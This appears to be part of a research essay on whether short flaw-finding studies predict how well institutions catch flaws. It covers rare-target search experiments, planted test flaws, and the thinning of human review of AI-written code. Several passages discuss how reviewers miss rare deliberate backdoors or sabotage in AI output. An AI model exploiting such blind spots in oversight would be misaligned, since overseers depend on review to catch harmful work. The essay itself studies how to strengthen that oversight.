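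Planting and tracing work best together. An institution can take natural flaws that its own reviewers missed, disguise them and plant them in new work. These make a more demanding test than invented flaws, but they still can't represent types of flaw that have never surfaced. Detecting those requires a new method, and the institution may not realise how much it had been missing until that method finds something, as happened with OpenBSD.

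## Do short studies also flatter reviewers?

Reviewers in short studies lack time, colleagues and tools, but they have some advantages they would lose at work. One is that there is usually something to find. Three of the four pieces of code in Microsoft's experiment had planted flaws, as did all of Braz's code and all three of the *BMJ*'s papers. A reviewer at work may go through dozens of sound designs before meeting a dangerous one.

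### People miss more of what they rarely see

In an experiment published in 2005, the vision researchers Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. When half the displays contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the miss rate rose to 16% when one display in ten had a target and to 30% when one in a hundred did.

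Training doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes a later experiment in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at spotting them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

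The closest comparison between a short study and an institution's ordinary work comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The local radio station WBUR (2011) reports that radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when they read 100 cases, half with cancer, in one sitting, and 30% when the same cases came up in ordinary clinic work, where cancer is rare. Wolfe warned that 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the set included many difficult cases. The radiologists presumably knew that the single sitting was a test, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

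Other medical evidence is mixed. Two earlier studies found that readers detected a smaller share of blood clots in the lungs and of wrist fractures when these were rarer, but a large radiology study from 2003 found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say that none was present. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not consistently decline, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. A reviewer who rarely sees a real flaw may therefore need stronger evidence before reporting one, which leads to more misses but usually fewer false alarms.

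The average effect in these studies is probably too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. The effect was also larger when researchers told people after each answer whether they were right. People who are repeatedly told there was no target learn that targets are rare. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think some laboratory studies overstate the problem in practice.

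Reviewers miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, but fewer may escape in total, leaving the institution safer. If 500 of 1,000 items are flawed and reviewers miss 7%, 35 flaws escape. If only 10 are flawed and reviewers miss 30%, 3 escape.

Flaws are common in much AI-written work. People who review changes like those in METR's study, for example, would encounter flaws too often to get used to finding nothing. But a particular type of flaw, such as a deliberate backdoor, can be extremely rare even where ordinary mistakes are common. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a phone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Reviewers who correct small mistakes every day may likewise have stopped looking for sabotage.

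### Why people stop looking

People who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises eye-tracking research showing that searchers look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. Under the simple search formula, misses would rise from 7% to 30% if people searched for a little under half as long. People also become more reluctant to report what they see, so shorter searches are only part of the real change. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

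All these experiments used pictures that people can search in seconds. A review of a long report might suffer less, because the reviewer has to read the text anyway, or more, because the reviewer's attention can drift over several hours. But the AI checker in Lijo's experiment behaved in much the same way, examining fewer figures after being told that the drafter rarely made mistakes.

### Do second thoughts help?

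Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses are slips of the finger. They asked 20 people to search pictures of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer, and to press one key if there was a tool and another if there wasn't. Half the participants could press a third key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

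| Pictures with a tool | Missed, with no chance to correct | Missed at first, with a chance to correct | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, corrections removed nearly two-thirds of the misses. People had evidently noticed many of these tools but had already pressed the usual key. In the group that couldn't correct answers, responses leading up to a missed tool were also about a quarter of a second faster than those leading up to a found one.

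Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect misses when people can correct their answers. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with ten people in each group. Even after corrections, people missed 10% of the rarest tools and 4% of the common ones. This difference could be real or due to chance.

The remedy has also failed in harder searches. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) report that the effect remained when people corrected earlier answers, confirmed each answer or were made to search for longer. People in an easy search may realise a moment later that they saw a hammer, but in a hard search they may never have looked at the target, or may have looked without recognising it, so they have nothing to correct. Reviewing a complicated design is probably more like the hard search.

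Researchers have tried several ways to make people search more thoroughly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. This didn't make them search more thoroughly. Showing half the objects at a time didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect either.

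Changing the question worked better. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the object most similar to the target in every picture, even when no target was there, which greatly reduced the effect. An institution could similarly ask every reviewer to name the weakest part of a design, even if the design looks sound. But somebody must then decide whether that part is really a flaw, and Becker and colleagues report that the effect returned when researchers added a similar second decision.

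### Practice with frequent targets

Wolfe and other researchers tested seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets in 2007, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of bags, 2% of which contained a weapon. At intervals they also searched ten sets of 40 bags in which half had a weapon, and the researchers told them whether each answer was right. They then missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the frequent ones.

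The improvement came with more false alarms, so people had mainly become more willing to report a weapon. Later experiments with baggage screeners and with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer found that bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless objects. But the benefit fades within a few dozen searches, so an annual training day is unlikely to have the same effect.

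Becker and colleagues scattered the known targets through the ordinary work, with feedback after each one. In their first experiment, with 102 participants, this improved detection of rare Ts among Ls about as much as a single burst did, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment, detection rose from 68% to about 76%.

The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for a T or an O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters resembling the targets they had seen most often. An institution that plants arithmetic errors in its reports may therefore train its reviewers to look for those errors, while learning little about whether they would notice a missing safety valve.

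Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener straight away when an image was fake. Authorities use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but Becker and colleagues think it may also directly help screeners find rare weapons.

Planted targets have not been shown to replace a second reviewer. Chen and Howe compared two independent searchers, with a third person to settle disagreements, against one searcher who also saw many planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, planting targets increased both detection and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from non-targets. The researchers had hoped to test the method in a clinical trial but decided they couldn't recommend one.

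### When two people search for something rare

In the 2007 experiments, two people who searched the same images missed about as many targets as the better of the two would have missed alone. When one missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

This result may not apply everywhere. Becker and colleagues cite a later experiment in which a second searcher did reduce the effect of rarity. Second readers in the Dutch breast screening programme also found extra cancers, even though cancers were rare. Still, two reviewers who expect to find nothing may both stop early, so a short study full of flawed items could exaggerate how much a second reviewer would add.

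### A test with a known purpose and small items

Participants in a flaw-finding study usually know they are there to find flaws. Knowing this can greatly affect what they catch, as it did when Braz told reviewers to look for security problems. At work, a reviewer may instead be checking whether a change fits the project's style or can go out before the weekend.

Being watched may also help reviewers catch more. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which recording searchers on video improved their detection overall, though it didn't reduce the effect of rarity. Institutions can have a similar effect by holding reviewers responsible for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation. A reviewer who will have to explain an approval to a court may be more careful than a paid volunteer, so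 observation doesn't always make reviewers perform better in a short study than they would at work.

Study items also have to fit into a session, and participants must be able to judge them without knowing the rest of the system. This can make the flaws easier to find, as an experiment on teaching videos shows. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built EduPanel, an AI system that rates such videos, and asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. They first scored each quality from 1 to 5, then saw the system's score and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

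The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They kept only the 26 errors that experts could verify from the video itself, without outside knowledge. This was sensible, because it would be unfair to test experts on errors they had no way to catch. But real errors can't always be verified from the video. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, and all 12 experts accepted it as essentially correct, while the AI system noticed the mistake.

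### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

Most short studies end when the participant reports a flaw or gives a verdict. In an institution, somebody then has to believe the report, delay the work and pay for a repair.

The EduPanel experts rated their agreement with each score on a five-point scale, and their ratings averaged 2.73 for the scores with planted errors and 3.85 for the correct ones. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, they caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

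However, the experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the 960 where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without revising their ratings.

These figures are weak evidence that people fail to act on what they notice. The experts could revise their own ratings, which they had given before seeing the AI's score, so an expert who saw a wrong AI score and kept a sound rating did the right thing. According to Dong and colleagues, only 17% of the revised ratings on planted errors moved towards the wrong score and away from the right one.

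The experiment does show how an institution can lose a useful warning. Storing only the final ratings would have hidden the experts' distrust of particular AI scores. Dong and colleagues suggest treating such disagreement as a reason for further review.

The Mayfield case is a clearer example of a warning that did not lead to action. A short review study would have counted the Spanish examiners' rejection of the FBI's match as a correct detection.

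### Less attention for each item

A participant in a short study may have only ten minutes to review a program, but has nothing else to review in that time. At work, a reviewer with 30 changes waiting may spend less than ten minutes on each.

Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in open-source projects from 224 organisations with prominent AI work by counting the comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of the code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate for changes with traceable AI use had fallen to 36% of its level in early 2024, before AI coding agents were common. For other changes it had fallen to 46%.

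Over the same period, people continued to review about 80% of changes without detected AI use. An institution that tracked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have seen no decline. Among accounts that submitted hundreds of automated changes, the share of changes with a human reviewer fell from about half to fewer than 30% by the end of the period.

The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. Multiplying that increase by the lower comment rates suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over far more code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with rates for whole groups of changes, but it fits with reviewers' attention staying roughly constant while the amount of code grew.

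Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read a clean change carefully and have nothing to say, or may ask an AI agent for a correction without leaving a comment. AI tools may have removed some of the small mistakes people used to comment on. The fall in comments is large enough to be worrying, but it doesn't prove that reviewers now miss twice as many flaws.

People who work in software also report that review is under strain. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers think human reviewers are overloaded.

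In the survey, 67% of respondents said that the changes submitted for review had grown, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code at 82% of respondents' organisations. But 58% said that developers understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Short studies avoid this lack of context because they use items that make sense on their own.

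Academic review faces a similar increase. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say the two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. If the number of referees and the time they can give stay the same, each paper will get about half as much attention. The organisers also require a video of an author explaining the work, which may help referees spot papers that their authors don't understand.

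### Concentrating on the decisions that matter most

An institution can divide its attention unevenly. A water agency can approve routine correspondence after a glance and spend two months on the design of a treatment plant. Averages such as comments per line are a poor guide to how carefully it reviews the plant, and a ten-minute experiment may still understate what the agency can catch in that decision.

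To do this, the agency has to know which items deserve the effort before reviewing them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how much damage they could do. Changes to payments, access rights or database structure would go to an engineer responsible for that area. Such rules take little effort to apply and probably catch many of the dangerous changes, but they might not have covered a small compression tool like xz.

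The benefit depends heavily on how good the sorting is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes contain a serious flaw, and that a quick review of everything would catch 7 of them. The institution instead picks 100 changes for thorough review and approves the other 900 unread. If the 100 include 8 of the flawed changes, reviewers can catch up to 8. They are also less likely to stop looking early, because flaws are eight times as common in what they read. If the 100 include only 4 flawed changes, the sorting has still found four times as many as random selection would on average, but thorough review can catch at most those 4, fewer than the quick review would.

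The institution can check its sorting by also reviewing a random sample of low-priority items. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits an AI company would need to find at least one piece of research that its staff don't adequately understand. For a 90% chance of finding a case, the company needs 9 audits if a quarter of the work has this problem and 45 if 5% does.

Random checks are good at exposing widespread problems like these but poor at finding a few dangerous items. If 2 of the 900 unread changes are flawed, reviewers would have to read about 615 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, even if they recognised every flaw they read. An institution that reads that many is no longer concentrating its effort.

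One important decision can also depend on a large amount of work. Approving a treatment plant may mean relying on hundreds of AI-written calculations, test reports and control programs. The agency can reserve its best people for the approval, but they still have to work out which of these the plant's safety depends on and read them closely enough to find errors.
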